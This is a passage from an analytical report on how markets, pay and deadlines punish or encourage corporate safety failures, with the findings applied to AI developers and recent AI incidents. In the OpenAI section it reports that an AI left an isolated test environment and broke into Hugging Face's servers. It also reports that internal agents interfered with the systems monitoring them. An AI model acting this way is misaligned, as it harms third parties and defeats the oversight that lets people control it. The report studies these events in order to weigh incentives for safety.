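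Armour and colleagues checked whether investors were instead reacting to the profits that a company would lose once it stopped the misconduct. They compared offences that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with others, such as poor protection of customers' confidential information, and found about the same reputational loss for both.

Fourteen cases is a very small sample, and the test statistic implies a standard error of about one percentage point, so the tests could have missed a reputational loss of more than 1 per cent in the cases that harmed outsiders. When the researchers put back most of the cases they had excluded, for a total of 80, the average fall after harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32 per cent and was significant on only one of their two statistical tests. The cases that harmed outsiders still showed no fall, so the difference between the two kinds of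 victim remained.

### Pollution and public criticism

Pollution provides a larger test, because most of its victims do no business with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied 478 environmental violations by US companies between 1980 and 2000. According to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the investment firm Mirova, they measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report and compared them with the fines, which they could document for 148 of the violations. Share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties, which left no significant reputational loss. Economists who later repeated the study with newer data reached the same conclusion.

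Public anger has a similarly uneven effect. Nicolas, Desroziers and colleagues (2023), in *ESG Reputation Risk Matters*, collected 114 million tweets about the large US companies in the S&P 100 index and identified 665 bursts of criticism between 2016 and 2022. To separate the effect of opinion from the cost of a fine, they excluded any burst within five trading days of an earnings announcement or a news report about a controversy. They report an average fall in share price of 0.29 per cent. Criticism about the environment in general had no detectable effect, while criticism about product liability was followed by a fall of 0.32 per cent, based on only 31 cases.

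A 0.29 per cent fall would cost a company worth $100 billion about $290 million. Even that may overstate the effect of a burst of criticism, because share prices had begun to fall the day before it. Some people may have been complaining about a company whose shares were already dropping.

Companies can also reduce the measured loss by not disclosing misconduct. In the University of Arkansas' *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions*, the researcher Romi reports that companies that disclosed their environmental sanctions, as US rules require, did worse on the stock market than those that hid them. Investors therefore react to some harm done to outsiders, though they may have been reacting to the cost of the sanctions.

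In a VoxEU column about the British results, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders, because the market penalizes companies so little in those cases. Regulators later fined banks far more heavily for manipulating interest rates and currency markets.

### Crashes and recalls

An air crash kills an airline's own customers, so the British results suggest that the airline would suffer a substantial reputational loss. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) investigated whether market forces make air travel safer. Karpoff and colleagues cite their work as evidence that reputation matters after air disasters.

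Aircraft manufacturers are a more interesting case for AI because they sell to airlines rather than to passengers. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that a manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He concluded that lawsuits and regulation could not explain the whole loss. Airlines have good reason to avoid an aircraft that their passengers are afraid to board, so a manufacturer can lose sales by harming people who never dealt with it.

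Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, do not accept that such losses make flying safer. They also found large share-price movements after accidents, but attributed them to investors using airline shares for short-term trading. They argue that the price falls therefore give airlines no direct reason to improve safety. A quick recovery in the share price would support their view. Prices did not recover within ten days in the British cases where customers or investors had suffered, but those cases mostly involved financial companies, so they can't settle the question for airlines.

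Passengers also learn little about an airline's safety from its accident record. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, points out that a single extra accident can greatly increase an airline's five-year accident rate. She describes 19 airlines that began flying jets after the US deregulated the industry in 1978. As a group, they had a much higher risk of passenger deaths than established airlines, but only three had any passenger deaths on domestic flights between 1979 and 1986. A passenger who checked the records of the other 16 would have seen no sign of the higher risk. Catastrophic AI incidents should be even rarer, so customers will learn even less from a developer's clean record.

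The evidence on recalls is disputed. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied recalls of drugs and cars and found that shareholders lost more than the direct cost of the recall. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly later re-examined the car recalls and found little reliable effect on share prices. Carmakers recall vehicles so often, and for such minor faults, that buyers may learn almost nothing new from many recalls.

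### What happens to rivals

After US authorities accused Volkswagen in 2015 of cheating on emissions tests, other German carmakers sold fewer cars in the United States, Bachmann and co-authors found. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to these rivals, but the rivals lost more sales than they gained because the scandal damaged the reputation of German cars. The case doesn't fit neatly into the division between harm to customers and harm to outsiders, because Volkswagen deceived its customers about their cars and the extra pollution harmed everyone who breathed it.

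The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lowered the share prices of other utilities that used nuclear power. Most electricity customers couldn't switch suppliers, so fear of stricter regulation is a more plausible cause than fear of losing customers.

An event study can miss a loss that rivals share, depending on which index it uses. Suppose an incident at one AI developer lowers its share price by 6 per cent and that of every other AI company by 4 per cent. A researcher who compares the developer with an index of AI companies will find an abnormal fall of only 2 per cent, but one who compares it with the whole stock market will find most of the 6 per cent.

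### What the estimates imply for AI developers

If AI follows the same pattern, a developer will probably lose the most trust when it leaks customers' conversations or its agent deletes a client's files. It will probably lose little trust over misuse that harms strangers, such as the wave of fraud in the first section's example.

But the victim's relationship with the company matters mainly because it affects what customers can learn from the incident about their own risk. A bank that uses OpenAI's agents could see a danger to itself in the Hugging Face break-in, although the victim was another company. It learns much less about its own safety when a scammer uses a model to write convincing emails. Harm to outsiders should therefore damage a developer's reputation more when it results from a fault that could also affect customers.

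An engineer who joined an AI developer because of its safety promises might leave over harm to strangers, even if no customers do. The British study can't show how often this would happen in AI, because most of its companies were banks, insurers and other financial firms, whose staff probably hadn't joined because of safety promises.

The size of the loss in other industries is much harder to apply to AI developers. In the previous section's main example, an early release gained the company $1 billion and carried a 4 per cent chance of an incident that outsiders would trace to it. Suppose that company is worth $500 billion. If it lost 2.31 per cent of its value, as the British companies did after harming customers or investors, L would be about $11.6 billion. The expected loss would be about $0.46 billion, which is less than the $1 billion gain, so the company should release the model.

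The figures from the accounting frauds lead to the opposite conclusion. Two-thirds of the average fall of 38 per cent is roughly a quarter of a company's value, or $125 billion here. The expected loss would be $5 billion, so the company should wait. Even the chief executive in that example, who counts only 54 per cent of the loss, would count it as $2.7 billion and wait too.

Most AI incidents probably resemble the British offences more than the frauds. A company that falsifies its accounts gives customers, lenders and investors reason to doubt everything else it tells them, but a model's misbehaviour may only show that the testers missed something. A developer that faked its safety tests or lied about an incident would be a closer parallel to fraud.

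AI incidents also differ from both kinds of case in ways that could raise or lower the loss. In the British cases, regulators had already established who was at fault. After an AI incident, the developer, the business that deployed the model and the person who used it may all blame one another, which could reduce the loss. But the loss could also be larger, because much of a young developer's value may depend on customers it has yet to win, who can choose a rival without replacing any software.

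## Do pay and deadlines lead companies elsewhere to cut safety?

The losses in the previous section show what misconduct and accidents can cost a company, but not how much weight its managers gave those costs beforehand. Some researchers have asked executives what they would sacrifice for a good quarter. Others have studied whether companies act differently when a deadline is close or when a chief executive's shares are about to vest (become the executive's to keep). Only some of these studies measured effects on safety.

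### What finance executives would give up

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at about 400 companies and interviewed 20. Asked what their company might do if earnings looked likely to miss the target late in a quarter, 80 per cent said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. Fifty-five per cent said it would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value, but only 8 per cent said it would alter accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can second-guess the accounts but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision. Shortening a round of safety tests would usually count as such a decision.

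Another question described a project that would return 16 per cent to a company whose capital costs 12 per cent. If the project lowered earnings by ten cents a share but left them exactly at the analysts' forecast, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 per cent on average. If the same ten cents made the company miss the forecast, the chance fell to 59 per cent. The project offered the same return in both versions, so the difference comes from the forecast.

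The survey's best-known figure is that 78 per cent of respondents would sacrifice value for smoother earnings. Other researchers sometimes cite it as the share who would do so to hit a target, which was a separate question. Most of the 78 per cent would make only a "small" sacrifice, and 2 per cent of all respondents would make a large one. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), by the same researchers, claimed that companies striving to hit targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds did. That claim is hard to check against the survey, because respondents rated sacrifices only as small, moderate or large.

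Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and they described hypothetical choices. Many also thought the sacrifice was right, because they believed the turmoil after a missed forecast can cost the company more. If they are right, the sacrifice may be in the company's interest.

### Investment when shares vest

Records of actual decisions avoid the problem of hypothetical answers, but a link between share sales and investment cuts proves little, because a chief executive who expects bad times may do both. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, looked instead at how many shares and options were due to vest in each quarter. Boards had mostly set the vesting dates several years earlier, when they couldn't have known the company's prospects for that quarter.

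The data cover 26,724 company-quarters from 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more stock, which is 16 per cent of the average amount. Annual growth in research and capital spending also slowed by 0.2 per cent of the company's assets, or about $1.8 million for a company of median size. Companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in these quarters, and chief executives tended to sell just after it. Stein's theory predicts this kind of behaviour from managers who are about to sell.

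The link was generally weaker under younger chief executives and at companies with more large shareholders. A bad decision can hurt a younger executive's career for longer, so career concerns can also encourage patience.

The spending cuts may have removed waste. Edmans and colleagues found that costs and sales growth didn't improve alongside the cuts, which is evidence against a general drive for efficiency, but they couldn't observe whether the abandoned projects were any good. A follow-up paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019), therefore examined share buybacks and takeovers, whose later results are easier to measure. Both were more common when more equity was vesting, and the companies' long-run share returns afterwards were worse. Ladika and Sautner's *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* also found that investment fell at companies that let options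 vest early because of a new accounting rule.

### Stock options and product recalls

A stock option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The owner gains if the share price rises above that level but loses nothing more once it falls below. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and releasing a model early will add $1 to the price but carries a 4 per cent chance of an incident that takes off $30. The expected share price after an early release is $99.80, so a shareholder should prefer to wait. A chief executive with options to buy at $100 has a 96 per cent chance of gaining $1 and a 4 per cent chance of gaining nothing, and so has a financial reason to release early. The options protect the executive from the loss however soon it comes.

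Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) tested whether paying chief executives in stock options makes companies less careful about their products. They used data from 2004 to 2011 on 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, and compared the share of options in each executive's pay over two years with product recalls in the following year. Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options had more recalls. According to Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25 to 75 per cent of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35 per cent. If that is a relative increase, a company with a 10 per cent chance of a recall would then have a 13.5 per cent chance.

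The effect was strongest among recently appointed chief executives and almost absent among founders. Gilroy (2015) reports in *Throwing caution to the wind* that the researchers suggest founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. The researchers did not test restricted shares, which have largely replaced options and lose value when a risk goes wrong.

A board that wants rapid growth may both grant more stock options and hurry products to market, in which case changing the pay alone would do little. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company partly chooses whether and when to announce one.

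*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* found that companies recalled faulty medical devices more slowly when their chief executives owned larger stakes, and that the delay was greater for the most dangerous faults. Waiting three more weeks nearly doubled the stock-market penalty on average, but made no significant difference for minor faults, according to Gies College of Business (2023). Some of the slower recalls may have involved faults that were harder to diagnose, which could also explain the larger penalties.

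An executive with a large shareholding may be more cautious before a launch, as in the second section's worked example, but slower to recall a product already on sale, because announcing the recall would immediately cost the executive money.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used a more direct measure of harm, workplace injuries. They matched injury reports from 2002 to 2011 with the earnings of the companies that owned the workplaces, producing more than 35,000 yearly records from 868 companies. They focused on companies that met analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by no more than two cents a share, because these companies are the most likely to have strained to meet the forecasts.

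CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) reports a roughly 12 per cent higher injury rate among employees of these companies. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* puts the range at 5 to 15 per cent and describes the difference as one injured worker in 24 compared with one in 27. Injuries were higher where output per employee rose and where discretionary spending fell, which is consistent with faster work and less training or supervision. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the cuts included safety spending.

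They also can't tell which companies pushed their workers hard to meet a forecast. A company that did so and still fell short counts as a miss, while another may have just met its forecast by luck. Both errors would tend to hide part of a real effect. On the other hand, a company that just meets its forecast because of a late rush of orders might have more injuries even if its managers weren't thinking about earnings.

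The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised insurance costs more, and where companies depended on government contracts. Governments may refuse bids from companies with poor safety records, so contractors could lose business soon after injuries increase. Caskey and Ozel think managers elsewhere overlook costs that are indirect and slow to appear, such as difficulty recruiting. Earlier work by Cohn and Wardlaw, which UCLA Anderson Review also describes, found that a company's value falls when its injury rate rises. Neglecting these costs may therefore hurt shareholders as well as workers.

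Other researchers have since applied the same comparison to other kinds of harm. UCLA Anderson Review reports that US companies' toxic releases were 15 per cent higher when the companies were close to their forecasts, and that companies that just met or beat their forecasts were nearly 14 per cent more likely to underpay staff illegally.

Attention from the stock market can also protect workers. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, invested more in safety, and more often wrote safety conditions into the chief executive's pay contract. The two results are compatible, since analysts may notice a poor safety record over several years and still tempt managers to cut corners on safety in a quarter when earnings are a cent short of forecasts.

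### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Deadlines may weaken safety checks even when the people deciding own no shares. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA, and in return the agency aims to decide on applications by set dates. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* says the target is to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

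Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied what happened to drugs after approval. Their data on approval times went back to 1950, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), so they could compare approvals before and after the deadlines began. Once deadlines were in place, many approvals came just before them. MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, reported that 14 per cent of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 others. That is about 14 drugs against six or seven, so reclassifying a few would change the ratio noticeably.

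Drugs that missed their review deadlines had fewer problems than those approved just in time, according to *News Briefs*. The late drugs should include many of the most difficult ones, which may take longer to review and cause more trouble later, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the problems with drugs approved just in time. The drugs approved at the deadline included Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

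FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, and the researchers published corrections, so the figures first reported in the press are best treated as rough. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern around informal deadlines. Drug approvals in several countries bunched in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and the drugs approved at those times later had more reports of serious harm. No law required regulators to finish by those dates, but they seem to have been trying to clear pending work.

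Carpenter and his co-authors wanted to keep reviews fast. According to Psychiatric Times, they argued that the agency could be just as quick with more staff and less reliance on deadlines.

### Is short-termism common?

None of these results shows that companies in general are too impatient. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that economy-wide evidence points the other way. Critics have warned since at least the early 1980s that American companies neglect the future. If they had been right, he argues, profits should have suffered by then, but they were close to record levels. Venture capital funds should also have earned consistently exceptional returns by funding the long-term projects that listed companies neglected, but he sees no sign that they have.

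Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, makes a similar case in *Missing the Target* (2022). Research spending has risen, and investors have long valued technology companies very highly even when their largest profits lay far in the future. Amazon, for example, raised money from shareholders for years while reporting little or no profit. Roe also points out that capital spending weakened in countries where stock markets have less influence than in the United States.

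Both arguments concern investment that eventually pays the company. Cuts to safety could be common without showing up in national profits, because workers, patients or neighbours bear much of the harm. A company could also invest patiently in research while testing its products carelessly. But Kaplan and Roe do give reason to doubt that a 12 per cent difference in injuries, or a $1.8 million difference in investment, shows that stock markets make companies shortsighted in everything they do.

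Private companies are a useful comparison because their shares have no daily price. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) matched listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested more and responded more strongly to new opportunities, and the gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. But owners run many private companies themselves, so ownership may explain the difference as much as the lack of a daily share price does. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) found that among natural gas producers, listed companies responded more to opportunities than private ones, probably because they could raise money more easily.

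In the survey by Graham and colleagues, executives of private companies were no less willing than the others to cut discretionary spending to reach a target. Eighty-six per cent said they would, though only 46 responses came from private companies. One of these executives said that smooth earnings kept the bank from getting nervous.

UCLA Anderson Review describes research showing that injury records improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies. The companies no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet. The new owners also had a financial reason to improve safety, because they planned to sell the companies and a buyer or stock exchange would inspect their safety records.

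### Deferred pay and clawbacks in banking

If executives care too little about losses that come after they are paid, the obvious remedy is to delay their pay. Banks have tried this on a large scale since the 2008 financial crisis. Under international standards agreed in 2009, banks should defer a substantial part of senior staff's bonuses, such as 40 to 60 per cent, for at least three years. Many banks can also claw back pay after misconduct or large losses. Since 2015, British rules have made senior bankers' bonuses subject to clawback for at least seven years.

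Economists still disagree about whether short horizons caused the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives had more at stake alongside shareholders did no better in the crisis, and perhaps did worse. Most of these executives had kept their shares and lost a great deal of money, which suggests that they misjudged the risk. But Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, argue that the top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had already been paid for years of risk-taking before they lost heavily in the collapse. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion.

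The best evidence on whether regulating pay reduces risk-taking comes from Britain, which introduced its pay code earlier than most countries. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) compared British banks with other British companies and with foreign banks. After the reform, the British banks deferred more of their chief executives' pay and took less risk, but more chief executives left voluntarily. Regulators were also raising capital requirements and supervising banks more closely in those years, and a comparison across countries can't fully separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the pay code.

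In theory, forcing banks to delay pay can make managers more or less careful, depending partly on the length of the delay. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, model a bank that can redesign the rest of a manager's contract when a regulator forces it to pay later. A moderate delay reliably makes managers more careful if they have good job offers elsewhere. If their outside offers are poor, the effect depends on how quickly information about their decisions emerges. A very long compulsory delay makes managers less careful, because rewarding care becomes so expensive that the bank accepts less of it.

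Clawbacks can also push executives towards behaviour that isn't covered. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, studied companies, mostly outside banking, that adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. The companies' accounting improved, but they made more use of other ways to raise earnings, such as cutting research. A clawback that applied only to publicly confirmed AI incidents might similarly give executives a reason to keep incidents quiet.

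### What carries over to AI developers

Investors who fund an AI developer through years of losses don't expect it to hit a quarterly profit forecast, so the earnings studies don't apply directly. But user numbers or a model's score against a rival's could create similar pressure. Graham and colleagues found technology companies somewhat more willing than others to give up a good project to avoid missing a forecast. The average chance of going ahead with the project was 51 per cent at technology companies and 61 per cent at the others. Those were ordinary technology companies with earnings to protect, so the finding is only weak evidence about AI developers.

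The drug studies seem closer to a release decision, because in both cases people have to judge by a certain date, from incomplete tests, whether a product is safe enough to release. A developer can move its launch date, while an FDA reviewer can't move a deadline set by law. But the December approvals suggest that even a date with no legal force can hurry a review, and a company has more reason to meet a launch date it has promised to customers than a reviewer has to finish by the end of a month.

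When launches are only weeks apart, a six-week delay can use up much of the time a model would be ahead of its rivals, which gives developers more reason to avoid delays. But they also lose less by skipping a doubtful model if a better one is nearly ready. Testers have less time to learn from one release before they must judge the next, especially if the first release's faults take months to appear.

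The risk from rushing an AI release depends heavily on which of the measured effects is closer to the truth for AI. Suppose we change the second section's example so that unhurried testing would leave a 1 per cent chance of an incident. If haste raised that chance by a relative 12 per cent, as in the injury study, the company's expected reputational loss would grow by about $29 million, far less than a $1 billion gain from launching early. If haste multiplied the chance by 14/3, the ratio in the first reports on drugs, the expected loss would grow by about $0.9 billion. The company would still gain slightly by launching early, but the expected harm to other people would rise by $2.2 billion. Neither ratio comes from software, and the second is based on about 20 drugs.

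Government contractors had a smaller increase in injuries because their customers looked at safety records. Banks and public agencies that buy AI models could put similar pressure on developers, but they would need something as easy to count as injuries. A developer's own test reports are a poor substitute if the developer decides what to test and for how long.

Deferred pay might suit AI developers better than many banks, since their staff have the good outside offers that Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's model requires. But those offers also make it easy for staff to leave, as some British bank chiefs did. Founders who already hold most of their wealth in the company need deferral less, and the recall study suggests that options would tempt them less than they would tempt hired managers. A founder who sincerely underestimates how likely an incident is would launch too early under any pay contract,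 much as the bank chiefs who kept their shares took risks that ruined their own savings.

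## What have AI incidents cost the developers behind them?

Losses in banking and aviation give only a rough idea of what an AI developer risks, but several developers have had public failures of their own since early 2023. For each failure, it is useful to know whom it harmed, what happened afterwards to the developer's users, revenue, valuation, hiring and treatment by officials, and how soon. This information is incomplete for every case, partly because private companies publish little about their finances and few companies reveal how many candidates turn down a job offer.

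### Google's Bard and Gemini

In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its new chatbot, with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 8 per cent that day, while the US market as a whole fell about 1 per cent. The fall took about $100 billion off Alphabet's value.

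Bard's mistake harmed nobody, and the chatbot had no public users to lose yet. Microsoft had demonstrated a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, so investors were probably worried that Google would fall behind. They doubted Google's skill at AI more than its care for safety, and a fall in share price for that reason can push a company to hurry as easily as to check its work. The shares had recovered by April.

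A year later, users noticed that Google's Gemini drew historical figures, including Nazi-era German soldiers, as people of various races. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024 and began to restore the feature about six months later. Alphabet's shares barely moved on the day of the pause or the day after, but as criticism spread they fell by more than 4 per cent on the following Monday, cutting the company's market value by tens of billions of dollars. An event study's estimate of the loss would therefore depend on which days it covered.

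By mid-March the shares were back above their earlier level, helped by a Bloomberg report that Apple was talking to Google about using Gemini in iPhones. That news could have lifted the price even if some customers still distrusted Gemini, so the recovery doesn't prove that the reputational damage was gone. The report does suggest that Apple, a very large potential customer, was still interested a few weeks after the pause.

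### Grok's posts and images

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and apologised. Six days after the posts began, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers, including xAI. Officials had presumably chosen the companies earlier, so the award shows only that xAI didn't lose the contract over the posts.

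*Wired* reported, however, that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned partnership after the posts. In September the agency announced a deal that let federal agencies use Grok for 42 cents each. If *Wired* was right, the posts delayed xAI's deal with the agency by about two months.

The second episode did far more harm. From late December 2025, people on X used Grok to sexualize photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI restricted the feature in January.

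The scandal did not visibly deter investors in xAI. On 6 January 2026 the company announced it had raised $20 billion, above its $15 billion target, although most investors had probably agreed to the terms before the scandal grew. Less than a week later the Defense Department said it would add Grok to its internal AI platform. In February SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so that price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

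In June, SpaceX sold outside investors shares worth $85.7 billion in what was then the world's largest stock-market listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Nobody can tell from the price what those investors thought of Grok, because they were also buying a rocket company and a satellite internet business.

Both episodes fit the British finding that companies lose little reputation when they harm outsiders. Many of the women in the photographs used X, but few were probably paying for Grok. Businesses that wanted Grok to write code learned little from the scandal about their own risk. It may have mattered more to researchers choosing an employer. Two of xAI's co-founders left in February 2026, but neither publicly gave the images as a reason, and xAI had already been losing founders.

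### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had left a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the test involved two models, one of which OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face was the direct victim, but customers who use OpenAI's agents also had reason to worry.

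The first loss was engineers' time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company had moved 25 per cent of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap. Business Today instead reported him as saying that OpenAI had paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects and moved engineers from them to security. The number of engineers moved could differ a good deal between the two versions if the paused projects were unusually large or small. In either version the time went on repairs, though the move may also have slowed work on products that customers were waiting for.

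Legal consequences followed more slowly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the disclosure. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed earlier signs of agents leaving the test environment. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. If customers accept that defence, they may blame the whole industry, in which case OpenAI's rivals will bear part of the loss.

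California is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it treated each of the 80 incidents Bonta mentions as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled ten million Californians and counted each person as a violation, OpenAI would owe $25 billion. With a range this wide, subtracting expected legal costs from a fall in the company's value would not give a useful estimate of reputational loss.

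A later change in OpenAI's business can't safely be attributed to the July break-in alone, because damaging facts came out in stages, as they did in the accounting frauds. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to interfere with the systems that monitor them. At least eight states were already suing over the harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and vulnerable adults.

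#### Revenue

Reports of OpenAI's revenue after the break-in differ by as much as $20 billion, and some measure different things. Companies often calculate annualized revenue, an estimate of what they would earn in a year if recent sales continued, by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. OpenAI's figure combines income from active subscriptions with a one-year projection of recent usage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026).

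| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $6.7bn | April to June 2026 | Revenue for one quarter |
| Nearly $70bn | September 2026 | Annualized revenue, as outsiders estimated it |
| About $50bn | September 2026 | Annualized revenue by OpenAI's method |
| About $50bn | End of November 2026 | Annualized revenue by OpenAI's method |
| $35bn | All of 2026 | OpenAI's forecast of revenue for the year |

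The $70 billion figure came from an unnamed source cited in CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* on 29 September. The source also said that annualized revenue had risen by more than 70 per cent since the start of July. Nine days after CNA's report, the *Financial Times* reported the lower figure from documents that investors had received. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, then corrected the $70 billion figure, which Axios had published first.

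Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* attributes the gap mainly to attempts to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic counts sales of its models through cloud companies such as Amazon. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* adds that investors had applied the 70 per cent growth to an estimate of $40 billion for August, which gives $68 billion. OpenAI had measured the growth from an earlier, lower starting point.

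The lower figure also fits the quarterly accounts better. Revenue of $6.7 billion between April and June is equivalent to about $27 billion a year. If annualized revenue then grew by 70 per cent to reach $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the start of July. With the same growth, a September figure of $70 billion would imply about $41 billion at the start of July, roughly 50 per cent more than the rate in the quarterly accounts.

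OpenAI's sales grew very quickly in the ten weeks after it disclosed the break-in. The source behind the first report credited business customers, whose spending had more than doubled since July. A story about uncontrolled agents should have alarmed these customers most. But GPT-6, which OpenAI launched in September, also raised sales sharply, so the growth shows how customers acted when they had both a reason for concern and a better product to buy.

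Growth then stopped, and at the end of November annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, almost 20 per cent below OpenAI's internal forecast for the quarter, according to Infobae, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* blamed much of this on GPT-6.2, a newer model that had a mixed reception. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as OpenAI expected.

This could be a delayed cost of the break-in, since a large company might take four months to review its suppliers. But distrust of OpenAI's safety should also have weakened sales of GPT-6, which surged in September. The break-in may instead have reduced revenue because engineers working on security had less time for GPT-6.2, though nobody has published evidence for that.

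#### Users and valuation

OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use its products each week and almost 100 million pay for a subscription, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. It had reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. These two figures are too far apart in time to show whether growth slowed after July 2026. OpenAI had already missed its own targets for users and revenue by April, before the break-in.

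A funding round in March valued OpenAI at around $850 billion, almost three times its valuation a year earlier, according to La Región. In September OpenAI tried to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, and was still struggling to raise the money after Anthropic's listing in November.

The $150 billion reduction probably wasn't a penalty for the break-in, because OpenAI chose the $1.4 trillion target about two months after disclosing the break-in, when investors already knew the main facts. The complaints that TechCentral.ie relays from the *Financial Times* are about the price, a quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion and the ambiguous annualized figures. Even the reduced target is 47 per cent higher than the March valuation, although no one has paid that price. OpenAI also postponed its stock-market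 listing to 2027, citing safety, which removed one chance to see what the public would pay.

Shares in other companies offer an indirect measure. SoftBank, a Japanese group with a very large investment in OpenAI, fell 7 per cent in Tokyo after the report of flat revenue. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, rose about 5 per cent on the mistaken report of $70 billion. A researcher could therefore look for abnormal returns in both companies' shares around 21 July. Oracle's would be less useful, because they depend on whether OpenAI can pay its bills, which a small loss of trust might not change.

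### Anthropic's withdrawn models

In June 2026, US export restrictions led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, for all customers. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes the six months before the shutdown, when Anthropic warned about the dangers of AI, called for a coordinated slowdown, and withheld its most powerful model before releasing it. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. xAI kept its Pentagon business through both Grok scandals, so how the government treats a developer is a poor measure of how much harm its models have done.

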